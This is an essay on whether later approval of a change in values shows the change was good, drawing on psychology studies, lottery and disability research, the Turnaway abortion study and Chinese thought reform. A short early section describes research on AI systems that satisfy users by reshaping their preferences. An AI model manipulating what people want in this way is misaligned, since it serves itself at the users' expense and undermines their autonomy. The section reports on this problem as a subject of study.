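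Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is less revealing when applied to a change of values. Someone who cares a certain amount about loyalty will probably think that people who care more are fanatics and people who care less are unreliable. She would judge a change in either direction by how much she values loyalty now, so she would object to both even if she had no bias toward the status quo. She could answer that her present level is right, but people at almost any other level could say the same. The test can still prompt her to look for a reason that does not depend on how much she already values loyalty.

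### AI systems that change what people want

AI researchers face this problem because an AI system trained to satisfy its users can sometimes do so more easily by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve, including the initial ones, the final ones and those the person has at each moment. It finds that each either risks encouraging influence people would not want or makes the system too cautious. The one closest to the two-sided test allows influence only if the person would rate it at least as highly as no influence under every set of preferences they might come to have. Some AI safety researchers would instead judge a change by whether people directed it themselves and could have slowed or stopped it. By this standard,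 repeatedly going to concerts in the hope of learning to love jazz differs from being manipulated into loving it by a cult, and gradually coming to love it through video recommendations falls somewhere in between.

The question also arises for an AI system's own values. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes the values it wants Claude to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that this training shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. It still asks to know where Claude disagrees. If training makes agreement likely whatever the document's merits, disagreement could be more informative than agreement, as regret was in the earlier calculation, provided that training did not also produce the disagreement.

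## Do people come to like whatever they chose or were given?

Later approval is weaker evidence that a change of values was good if people come to like things simply because they have ended up with them. If that tendency is strong enough, they will approve of good and bad changes alike. Psychologists have tested for it since the 1950s, mostly with small choices between things such as toasters, art prints and photographs.

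### A choice between two appliances

For *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm told 225 women at the University of Minnesota that they were helping with market research. Each student rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most could choose one of two products they had rated. The experimenter boxed the chosen product and put it with the student's belongings. The student then read reports on some of the products and rated all eight again.

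When the two products had started close together and the reports did not cover them, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.26 points on average and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, so the gap between them widened by 0.92 points. Brehm explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with one another or with what they have done, and try to remove the conflict. A student who has taken the toaster is bothered by the lamp's good points, so she starts to think less of it, as Elster's fox did of the grapes.

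Brehm gave another 30 students a product without letting them choose. After he corrected for random variation in ratings, their liking for the gift had not changed at all. This suggested to him that choosing, not owning, had changed the other students' ratings. One group of 30 is not enough to settle this, though, because he mentions earlier studies in which people did come to like an object more once they owned it.

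### The ratings could spread even if nobody changed her mind

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen pointed out a flaw in this design in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. A rating is a rough measure of what someone likes, and a choice gives further information about it. Later ratings may therefore move towards the choice even if the person's preferences haven't changed, because the choice reflected preferences that the first ratings didn't capture.

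Suppose that 100 students hurriedly rate the toaster 6 and the lamp 5. In fact, 75 of them like the toaster better and 25 like the lamp better. They all choose what they really prefer, and their second ratings are accurate:

| | Toaster, first and second rating | Lamp, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|
| 75 who choose the toaster | 6, then 6.5 | 5, then 4.5 |
| 25 who choose the lamp | 6, then 4.5 | 5, then 6.5 |
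| Average of all 100 | 6, then 6 | 5, then 5 |

No student's preferences have changed, yet in both groups the chosen product's average rating rises and the rejected one's falls. If an experimenter gave all 100 students a toaster without offering a choice, its average rating would stay at 6. The ratings of the products Brehm gave as gifts also stayed the same. Brehm left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, but even if we left out the 25 students here who prefer the lamp, the toaster would still appear to gain half a point from being chosen.

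Chen and Risen found the same mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds. Each child had three stickers that they seemed to like equally. The child chose one sticker (A) over another (B), then chose between B and the third sticker (C). Children picked B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the three as ABC, ACB or CAB, and in two of those three orders the child likes C more than B. If the orders are equally likely, children with fixed preferences would pick B about 33% of the time.

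To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of the students chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth before ranking them all again. The other half chose after the second ranking, so their choice could not have affected it. The two prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who had already chosen and by 1.75 places among those who had not, a difference that could easily have been chance.

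In a second experiment, students knew they would get the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places when the choice came first and by 0.94 when it came last. At face value, about half of the apparent change was real, but the evidence for a difference between the two orders was borderline.

### What is left after the correction

Chen and Risen supported their objection with a proof that fixed preferences will produce spreading under certain general conditions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that the proof is wrong as stated, though a narrower version works. The example of the invented toaster ratings does not depend on the proof, because it is only meant to show that the design *can* mislead.

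Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point to experiments with blind choices, in which people choose without seeing which option is which. Such a choice can't reflect what they like, yet they still tend to favour the option they believe they picked.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants in all. They found a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that journals had inflated it by publishing only successful experiments. If two separate groups with bell-shaped scores differed by that much, a random person from the group that chose would show a larger shift than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time.

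The effect may not appear in every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on risky decisions that found no support for it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also found no effect when participants had explicitly compared the items. On balance, choosing probably makes people like some things slightly more. Brehm's method could not have shown this, and fifty years of experiments that copied it probably exaggerated the effect.

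### Students who argued for higher fees

Changing an opinion is more like changing a value than choosing a print is. In another common test of dissonance, researchers have people write an argument for something they oppose, then ask what they think of it. According to the usual theory, people who felt free to refuse should change their minds more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote.

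Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the unpopular policy. The experimenters told one group to write arguments for the policy. They asked a second group to do the same but reminded them that they could refuse. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for a university committee to consider. Most students had given their opinion of the policy at least a week earlier, on a scale from 1 to 9.

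| | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics | 0.47 |

Writing in favour of the policy made students about half a point more favourable than writing about something else. Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference, even though students given that freedom felt much freer. The researchers based their test on a 1983 experiment that had reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten people in each group.

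Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy, which fits poorly with the theory that people change their minds to relieve discomfort. The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments for the policy. Sleegers (2024) adds in *When replication fails*, a reply to critics, that studies in this field have often been too small.

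These results suggest that pressure need not stop people from coming round to a view, although an experimenter's instruction is very mild pressure. They also suggest that the change is limited and falls short of conversion. After arguing for higher fees, students still rated the policy at about 2.6 out of 9. Most had gone from opposing it very strongly to opposing it slightly less strongly.

### Defending a choice one never made

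In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) separated choosing from believing that one has chosen. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some cases, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only a third of the swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd. The rest of the time, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

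The participants then chose from all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. They chose the same face as before in 93% of ordinary pairs, so most of their first choices had not been random, but in only 57% of swapped pairs. When they later rated each face on its own on a 10-point scale, they rated their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face in ordinary pairs, but only 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs. Chen and Risen's objection has little force here, because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap, and the participants had originally chosen a different face from the one they were given.

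In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried a similar trick on supermarket shoppers. The shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then explained their preference while sampling the one they had not preferred. According to Johansson and colleagues, people have also failed to notice reversals of their moral judgments, and a version of the trick strongly affected voting intentions a week before a national election.

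In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered some of the answers people had given to a political questionnaire, then showed them the altered answers. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. Their opinions shifted towards the false answers, and some of the shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give arguments for the views they supposedly held.

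This complicates two proposals for deciding when to trust later approval. Howard suggested that a psychiatrist's patient might come to have her own reasons for her new belief, and Harman advised asking parents for their reasons. But people can sincerely give reasons for a preference they never had, and giving those reasons may strengthen the preference. So we can learn little about what caused someone's approval of a change from their ability to defend it. Their reasons may still be good, and other people can judge them on their merits, as with the two converted believers.

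### When there is no going back

Many changes of values are hard to reverse, and people may try harder to be satisfied with what they cannot change. LibreTexts' *Post Decisional Dissonance* says that dissonance is greater after a decision that is hard to undo, because people can no longer reduce it by choosing again.

In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students make prints and choose one to keep. Some could exchange it over the next few days, while others had to make a final choice immediately. Students who could exchange their print ended up liking it less than those who could not. People did not expect this difference, and most preferred to be able to change their minds.

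If larger decisions work in the same way, we should be most cautious about approval when there is no way back. The clown could not have his childhood legs again, so he had every reason to make the best of his walk. This is a further reason to trust Jane, who could drop her music class, more than a recruit whose movement punishes people for leaving. (Some of the support that laws gain once they are in force may also come from people making peace with something they cannot easily avoid.)

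Parenthood is a commitment that people cannot easily undo. In *Idealizing Parenthood to Rationalize Parental Investments* (2011), Richard Eibach and Steven Mock had parents read about how much it costs to raise a child. Some also read that grown children often support their parents later. Those who read only about the costs agreed more strongly with idealised statements about how rewarding parenthood is. In a second experiment, thinking about the costs also made parents say they enjoyed time with their children more.

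If parents were simply giving honest testimony, a reminder of the costs should normally make them less enthusiastic, not more. The results suggest that parents who have given up the most may exaggerate the rewards the most, which gives Harman's Cecile a reason to ask about particular gains and losses. But the experiments compared two groups of parents, so they can only show that a reminder of the costs raises enthusiasm, not how much of parents' ordinary gladness is rationalisation. A parent who idealises family life may also have a child who makes her very happy.

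### Remembering the earlier self

People can make a change look better by misremembering the old situation, even without rationalising the new one. They may also forget that they changed at all. George Goethals and Richard Reckman showed this in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), a study of high-school students' opinions about busing children to integrate schools. The students later joined discussions in which a well-prepared accomplice of the experimenters argued against their position, and many changed their minds. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers and said that they would check, but the students still remembered views much closer to their new ones.

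Someone who remembers always holding their present view won't see any change to approve or regret. If asked whether their earlier self would have objected, they may sincerely say no. A two-sided test that relied on their memory would then pass almost any change.

In other cases, people exaggerate how much they have changed. For *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross had students rate their study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Afterward, students who took the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not improve grades, but the students who took it expected better ones, and months later they remembered their grades as better than they had been.

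These two errors seem to conflict, but Ross later proposed an explanation for both: people work backwards from what they are like now, using their beliefs about how much they are likely to have changed. Because they expect opinions to stay the same, they recall their old opinion as closer to the new one than it was. They expect courses to help, so they recall starting out worse than they did.

Anne Wilson and Ross found that people criticise their past selves even when they have no course to justify. In one study in *From Chump to Champ* (2001), students rated themselves early in a term and again later. Their self-ratings did not improve, but at the later date they rated their earlier selves lower than they had at the time, and so believed they had got better.

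People who have changed their values usually think they changed for the better, so they may be especially likely to make this mistake. A convert might remember his old life as emptier than it felt at the time. The conversion may have shaped part of what he remembers, so remembering both lives may not make him the better judge. Diaries, letters and interviews from before the change can correct such memories, as the students' first ratings did. But they can show only what he thought then, and he may have been wrong about how empty his life was.

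### From art prints to values

Liking a print slightly more is very different from approving of a new set of values. The student who chooses a Monet over a Van Gogh keeps the same taste in art and only rates the two pictures slightly differently. A change of values alters the standard a person uses to judge that change, so self-ratification would still be a problem if none of these experiments had found an effect.

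Rationalisation could add to the problem, but an effect as small as the one in the corrected experiments would not make approval worthless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people approve of a change when their satisfaction with it passes a certain point. People whose values improved average half a standard deviation above that point, and people whose values drifted average half a standard deviation below it. There are equal numbers of each, and rationalisation raises everyone's satisfaction by the same amount:

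| Boost from rationalisation | Improved people who approve | Drifted people who approve | Approvers who improved | Disapprovers who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 82% | 46% | 64% | 25% |
| 2 standard deviations | 99% | 93% | 52% | 9% |

With a boost of 0.4, approval is still fairly good evidence. The boost would have to be about five times as large to make approval nearly as uninformative as it was in the earlier calculation. Regret becomes more informative as the boost grows, because only very dissatisfied people still express it.

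Real changes of values might well involve a larger boost than a single choice between two similar pictures. Someone who joins a strict religious order may defend it hundreds of times, give up a career for it, and live among people who praise them for staying. But they also have years to notice that they are lonely or bored, whereas Chen and Risen's students had a few minutes with a postcard. The longest of the follow-ups on shifting preferences described here, Strandberg's, lasted a week, so we cannot tell from these experiments which influence is stronger over a lifetime.

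## How do earlier and later judgments compare over years?

Some researchers have followed people for years after a major life change, and their findings bear on how far to trust the judgments of both the earlier and the later self. If people become content again whatever happens to them, the later self's contentment is no evidence that a change was good. The earlier self's objections also carry much less weight if people cannot foresee what they will feel or value.

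### Lottery winners and accident victims

Psychologists call the return towards an earlier level of happiness after a good or bad change *hedonic adaptation*. The best-known evidence comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978) by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of at least $50,000 in the Illinois lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people who had lost the use of their limbs in accidents within the past year. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5:

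| | Before | Now | Expected in a couple of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| Comparison group | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 |

The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though their average was above the middle of the scale. People often retell the study as if all three groups were equally happy. The winners were not detectably happier than the comparison group, but with only 22 people in each group, a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations could not be distinguished from chance. The researchers also had no ratings from before the wins or the accidents. The accident victims remembered their past as much happier than the comparison group did, perhaps because the accident had made it look better.

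Later researchers used national surveys that question the same people every year, so they had ratings from before the change. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, the psychologist Richard Lucas used two such surveys, from Germany and Britain, and concluded that "adaptation is not inevitable". People adapted to marriage within a couple of years. But happiness fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations among people who developed a long-term disability (679 in one survey and 272 in the other), and it recovered little over the following years. Lucas and colleagues also found that people who lost their jobs remained less satisfied even after finding new ones.

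Estimates of recovery depend partly on the statistical method. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, analysed one of the same surveys differently and estimated that people recover about 30% to 50% of the well-being they lose when they become disabled, depending on the disability's severity. They call their calculations illustrative.

Good fortune can also have lasting effects. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. The survey asked separately how happy people were and how satisfied they were with their lives "all in all", according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, and the difference did not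 shrink over time. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, so a person can evidently become more satisfied with her life without feeling much happier.

So people who become disabled or win the lottery don't automatically report being satisfied, and many report otherwise. This counts against the extreme view that later judgments tell us nothing about how a life is going. An average fall in satisfaction after disability doesn't show that disability itself makes life worse, since people who become disabled often lose work and income too. It is also compatible with the testimony, which Barnes defends, of the many disabled people who say they are no worse off.

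Even a full recovery in someone's ratings could mean several things. Suppose a keen runner rates her life 8, loses the use of her legs, and rates it 4. Five years later she rates it 7. She may have found work and friends that her earlier self would also have welcomed. Or her values may have changed, so that she no longer cares about running and cares more about music. Or she may now use the scale differently because she compares herself with people she met in hospital. The surveys record a 7 in all three cases. The self-ratification problem arises only in the second, and even there she might be satisfied with her life and still wish she had never lost the use of her legs.

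### Do people know how they will feel?

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call people's predictions of their own feelings *affective forecasts*. They argue that people usually overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. In a 1998 study by Gilbert, Wilson and others, junior academics expected to be much happier for several years if they won tenure, a permanent post, than if they were refused it. But among academics considered for tenure in the previous five years, those who got it were not reliably happier than those who didn't.

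Wilson and Gilbert explain such errors partly by what people leave out when they imagine the future. An academic who thinks about being refused tenure pictures the refusal, but not the new job, the children's birthdays and the football matches that will fill the years after it. People also overlook how good they are at making the best of a disappointment. The photography students made the same mistake when they did not expect to grow fonder of a print they could not exchange.

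Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the apparent error came from asking two different questions. Researchers asked people how they would feel if some event happened, and later asked how they were feeling in general. Suppose a voter predicts that her happiness will be 2 out of 10 if her candidate loses. A week after the defeat, she reports a 7 while at a picnic. She might still have answered 2 if asked how she felt *about the election*, which may be how she understood the original question. When Levine's team asked about feelings towards the event both times, people predicted much more accurately how strongly they would feel. Wilson and Gilbert replied that people had also overestimated their reactions in studies without this flaw.

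Both sides may be right about different predictions. Someone deciding where to live wants to know how she will feel day to day, and she may well exaggerate how much the move will affect that. But approval of a change is an attitude towards the change itself, which is closer to what Levine's second question measured. People may therefore predict their later approval better than their later mood, though this would take little skill, since nearly everyone approves of changes in their own values.

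### The end-of-history illusion

A person who predicts her feelings well could still be wrong about her values. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of whom they recruited through the website of a French-language television programme. To study values, they asked about 2,700 people to rate how important aims such as achievement, pleasure and security were to them. Some then gave the ratings they thought they would have given ten years earlier, and others gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later.

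The researchers compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older. For example, 28-year-olds predicted how their values would change by 38, and 38-year-olds reported how theirs had changed since 28. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. Older people reported less change than younger people, but they still underestimated how much they would change. The researchers found the same pattern for personality and preferences, such as favourite foods and hobbies.

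They also asked a smaller group about concert tickets. Some people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier. The participants seem to have expected their current tastes to last longer than their past ones had.

This comparison depends on the older people's memories, and people sometimes exaggerate how much they have changed, as the students on the study-skills course did. Quoidbach and his colleagues checked the remembered changes in personality against those in an American study that had measured the same people about ten years apart, and the two were similar in size. They had no such check for the remembered changes in values.

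The method could also make sensible predictions look like mistakes. Suppose a woman rates the importance of adventure at 5 out of 10. She is sure her rating will change, but thinks it equally likely to rise to 7 or fall to 3. Her best single estimate is 5, so researchers who compare the two ratings would record a prediction of no change, although she expects a change of two points. This objection is weaker when researchers ask people directly whether they will still have the same favourite band.

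Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura (2022) found a larger gap between remembered and predicted change in personality and life satisfaction among Americans than among Japanese people, so the illusion may not be equally strong everywhere. A better test for values would ask people to predict their own ratings ten years ahead, and then question the same people ten years later.

If the illusion is real, the earlier self has a weaker claim to make lasting decisions for the later one. Parfit's young Russian is an exception, because he expects his ideals to fade. But the illusion is no reason to think the later values will be better. Someone who badly underestimates how much she will change may be underestimating how much worse she will become.

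### Patients who have lived on both sides

A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Surgeons can reverse some colostomies once the bowel has healed, so some people have lived with one and then without it. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues asked current patients, former patients, and members of the public to judge life with a colostomy.

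A study of colostomy patients used the time trade-off method, in which people say how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid a condition. Someone who would accept eight healthy years instead of ten years with a colostomy values life with one at 0.8. Former patients gave lower values than current patients did, and their answers were close to those of the public, most of whom had never had a colostomy.

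Both groups of patients seem to be the kind of judge Mill wanted, since all of them had lived both with and without a colostomy. Yet they disagreed, and each group's answers were relatively favourable to its own condition.

The former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped. They had undergone another operation to reverse the colostomy, and it would have been easier to think this worthwhile if life with the bag had been awful. Current patients, however, may have exaggerated how well they were doing. We cannot tell from the study which group was more accurate. The patients were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with reversible colostomies often have different illnesses from those with permanent ones.

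A later study by Smith and colleagues, *Happily Hopeless* (2009), suggests another explanation. In the months after bowel surgery, patients with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives, while those who could hope for a reversal did not. People who are waiting for a condition to end may have less reason to build a life around it. A former patient might then remember accurately that the colostomy was miserable, but she is remembering a year of waiting, while a current patient with a permanent colostomy may be describing a life she has built around it.

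### Women who had an abortion and women refused one

The Turnaway Study comes unusually close to a comparison across outcomes, because it followed people who sought abortions in the United States and questioned both those who got one and those who did not. A dispute about later regret had already reached the Supreme Court. In 2007 Justice Anthony Kennedy, upholding a ban on one method of abortion, wrote that he knew of "no reliable data" but that it seemed "unexceptionable" to conclude that some women come to regret their abortions.

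Rocca, Kimport and colleagues (2015) describe in *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* how researchers recruited women at 30 clinics between 2008 and 2010. Each clinic had the latest limit for abortions within 150 miles, and these limits ranged from ten weeks of pregnancy to the end of the second trimester. One group had abortions in the two weeks before the clinic's limit. The clinics turned away a second group because they arrived up to three weeks after the limit. A third group had abortions in the first trimester.

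Interviewers telephoned the women about eight days after they sought an abortion and then every six months for five years. The first round reached 956 women, 231 of whom had been refused because they were past the clinic's limit. Women just inside and just outside a clinic's limit should be fairly similar. *Introduction to the Turnaway Study* (2022), a summary by ANSIRH, the University of California research group that ran the study, reports that credit records showed similar finances for women who had abortions and women who were refused them in the three years before the pregnancy.

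In *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 667 women who had abortions. At every interview, the women were asked whether, given the situation, the decision had been right for them. They could answer yes, no or don't know, and the researchers counted "don't know" as "no". The researchers instead asked women who had been refused an abortion whether they still wished they could have had it, and published the answers of 161 of them in 2021.

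| | Had an abortion: it was the right decision | Refused: still wish they could have had it, or don't know |
|---|---|---|
| One week | about 95% | 65% |
| First interview after the birth | | 12% |
| Around the child's first birthday | about 95% | 7% |
| Five years | about 95% | 4% |

The often-quoted figure of 99% approval among women who had abortions comes from a statistical model that adjusts for dropout and other differences between the women. Estimated approval was 97.5% after a week and 99.0% after five years. Even among women who had found the decision very difficult, it was 94.6% at first and 97.9% at the end.

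The change among the women refused an abortion is more striking. All of them had gone to a clinic to end the pregnancy, and five years later hardly any still wished they had been able to. About a third no longer wished for the abortion just a week after the refusal. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, reported in 2013 that after a week 49% of the women turned away felt some relief and 50% felt regret, compared with 41% of women who felt regret after having abortions near the limit. In interviews, some of the refused women linked their later change of feeling to their growing bond with the child.

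These results fit Harman's point that people can be glad either way. Most of the women came to accept whatever had happened, so their acceptance is weak evidence of which outcome was better for them.

The earlier judgments differ much more. The women who had abortions wanted them beforehand and approved afterwards, so their abortions pass the two-sided test, while the refusals fail it because those women objected at the time. This difference matters for deciding whose wishes to respect. It is weaker evidence about which outcome was better for the women, because when they sought an abortion they could not yet love the particular child they might have.

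The similar percentages also make it easy to miss that the two questions differ. A mother who no longer wishes she had had an abortion may still think she was right to ask for one. To compare the groups properly, researchers could ask everyone both whether seeking an abortion was the right decision and whether they now wish the clinic had given them the other answer.

### Accepting a refusal and being harmed by it

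The women who were refused an abortion may have come to terms with the refusal and still have suffered from it. ANSIRH reports that being refused almost quadrupled the odds that a woman's household income would fall below the poverty line. Women who were refused also had more debt and lower credit scores for years, and those who gave birth reported more chronic pain and worse general health. Two women died of causes related to pregnancy or childbirth. The women who were refused were more anxious and had lower self-esteem soon afterwards, but the two groups' mental health was similar within six months to a year.

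Judging the refusals by whether the women still wished for an abortion would therefore miss much of the harm. Their earlier and later selves could both recognise that harm, because the women had presumably wanted to be healthy and solvent all along. The most common reason they gave for seeking an abortion was that they could not afford a child.

Some of the women may also be satisfied partly because they have come to hope for less, like the deprived people Sen described. *The effect of abortion on having and achieving aspirational one-year plans* found that women who were refused abortions were less likely than women who had them to have hopeful plans for the coming year, especially about work. It suggests that many had scaled back their plans after the refusal.

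A change in what people want doesn't necessarily mean that their values have changed. In *Access to abortion and subsequent fertility preferences and reproductive outcomes in Nepal*, which followed women for five years, those who had abortions were later more open to having a child than those who were refused and gave birth, though the two groups had wanted similar things at the start. The women who gave birth after being refused were closer to the number of children they wanted, so they could have given a different answer without any change in values.

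### Both sides cite the study

Supporters of abortion rights usually cite the approval of the women who had abortions and the hardship of those who were refused. Opponents cite the women who were refused and no longer wish they had had an abortion. Monica Snyder, who directs the anti-abortion group Secular Pro-Life, restates the 4% figure as 96% who no longer wished they had aborted. She adds that many of the financial differences between the groups had narrowed or disappeared by the end of the study.

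Snyder also complains of a double standard. She says the researchers describe the first group's approval as "decision rightness" but treat the second group's as a way of coping. She has a point, because we cannot call approval insight in one group and adjustment in the other merely because we prefer one outcome. The groups still differ, since the women who had abortions were approving of something they had chosen, and had approved of it from the start. And the 96% is a poor argument for refusing the next woman who asks, because the clown's father could have made the same argument about broken legs.

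Reardon, Rafferty and Longbons (2023), in *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction*, doubt that women who had abortions approved of their decisions as widely as the Turnaway Study suggests. Two of the three work for anti-abortion institutes. They object that few eligible women took part and that a yes-or-no question cannot record mixed feelings. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to join, and 85% of those completed the first interview, so the researchers heard from about 32%. If 95% of these women approved but only 80% of the others would have, the overall figure would be about 85%. Rocca and colleagues reply that such participation is normal for a five-year study of a stigmatised service, and that they see no reason why women's decisions to join would depend on how their feelings would later change. About 72% of participants were still giving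 interviews in the last two years, and those who left had not differed from those who stayed in their early answers about whether the decision was right.

Reardon and colleagues ran their own online survey of women aged 41 to 45, of whom 226 reported having had an abortion. On a sliding scale, 83% mostly agreed that it had been the right decision given their situation. Only 33% said they had wanted it and that it was consistent with their values. Another 43% had accepted it although it was inconsistent with their values or preferences, and about nine in ten of these women still mostly agreed that it had been right. Memory may have altered the survey answers, because many of the women were recalling decisions made long before, whereas the Turnaway interviews began within days.

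The phrase "given my situation" may explain much of this. In the same survey, 60% said they would have preferred to give birth if they had had more money or support from others. Someone can believe she made the best choice available and still object to the conditions that made it the best, like a woman who wears a veil to keep her neighbours' respect.

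## Does approval of imposed values outlast the pressure?

The women whom clinics turned away came to accept an outcome that nobody had tried to make them like. In the early 1950s, by contrast, Chinese officials ran a programme called thought reform, which aimed to replace people's values with Communist ones. Some foreigners came out of Chinese prisons praising the officials who had locked them up. Researchers questioned some of them again years later, so we can see how much of their approval remained when nobody was enforcing it.

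If approval disappears soon after the pressure does, the pressure was probably sustaining it. Lasting approval is harder to interpret, because either good reasons for the values or a very thorough process of imposing them could explain it.

### Confession and re-education

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton spent seventeen months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 interviewing 25 Westerners who had gone through thought reform in prison and 15 Chinese, most of whom had gone through it at universities or special "revolutionary colleges". Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes a programme that combined confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past, with re-education in Communist ideas. The Westerners, more than half of them missionaries, had typically spent one to five years in prison, usually on flimsy or invented charges of spying.

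Interrogators treated a prisoner's arrest as proof of guilt, and cellmates who were trying to reform themselves criticised anyone who lagged behind. Lifton met many of the Westerners within days of their release. Before he would talk, one French doctor wanted to know whether Lifton was on the "people's side" or the imperialists'.

Lifton visited many of the Westerners again three or four years later. Only one of the 25, a Jesuit priest, was still truly a convert. Lifton knew of only one or two more among the scores of other Western prisoners he had heard about. Most of the 25 were now harsher critics of Communism than they had been before their arrest.

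The programme still had lasting effects on them. Several of the missionaries kept asking themselves whether they had been agents of imperialism, as their interrogators claimed, and some studied the history of Western missions to find out. The charge had some truth. Lifton quotes Kenneth Latourette, a historian who belonged to the Protestant missionary movement, who wrote that the Church "had become a partner in Western imperialism". One priest came to criticise much of what his Church had done in China but rejected the exaggerated charges. His self-criticism deserves more trust than the praise prisoners gave their captors, because he checked it once he was free, against evidence his captors did not control.

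The Westerners also consistently said that the experience had strengthened them and made them more sensitive to other people. Lifton suspects that this came from surviving an extreme ordeal, as people sometimes feel better after other kinds of severe stress. If so, their sense of benefit supports neither Communism nor their captors' methods.

The 15 Chinese cannot show how often thought reform worked on Chinese people, because they had all chosen to leave for Hong Kong. Lifton calls them essentially failures of the programme. In early interviews they tended to recite anti-Communist clichés, and they described their mixed feelings only after weeks or months. They were refugees, some of them living on aid, and Lifton thought they were partly telling an American what they thought he wanted to hear. A single interview soon after someone's escape could therefore make their disapproval look simple,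 just as their approval had looked simple during the programme. Lifton (1968) later recalled that Chinese intellectuals he had interviewed had taken up one set of beliefs after another and could readily drop each one, whatever their experience of thought reform.

### What the American prisoners kept

Schein, Schneier and Barker (1961) interviewed 15 American civilians three to five years after they left Chinese prisons. Their book's title, *Coercive Persuasion*, is their name for what newspapers called brainwashing. They looked for people who had either changed noticeably or resisted the full force of the programme, so their sample shows the range of responses but not how common each one was.

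Some prisoners signed confessions they did not believe. Others came home praising their captors' leniency in stock phrases, then began to doubt what they had said after a few weeks to a year. A very small group kept much of their new outlook. They worried about being selfish or snobbish and lost interest in money and success. Some alternated between calling prison a valuable experience and a horrible one. Even in this group, Schein and his colleagues found nobody who had transferred their basic loyalty to the Chinese Communists.

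One prisoner's story shows how a sound criticism can make a false one easier to accept. Before his arrest, he had found a man dead on a friend's doorstep, apparently from starvation. In prison he remembered feeling more annoyed that his day was spoiled than sorry for the man, and he concluded that he had been selfish. He could have agreed with that before his arrest, had he thought about it. But he also came to believe that he had been a spy, which Schein and colleagues say he never was by American standards. His remorse about the dead man does not support his confession of espionage, even though both were sincere and came from the same process.

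The prisoners who changed most were also the most likely to remember prison as fairly comfortable. Their memories may have been partly accurate, because most of them had been in the better-run prisons in or near Peking. But they were no longer using the standard they had arrived with. They compared prison with what they might have suffered under the previous Chinese government, whereas other Americans compared it with life outside or with prisons at home.

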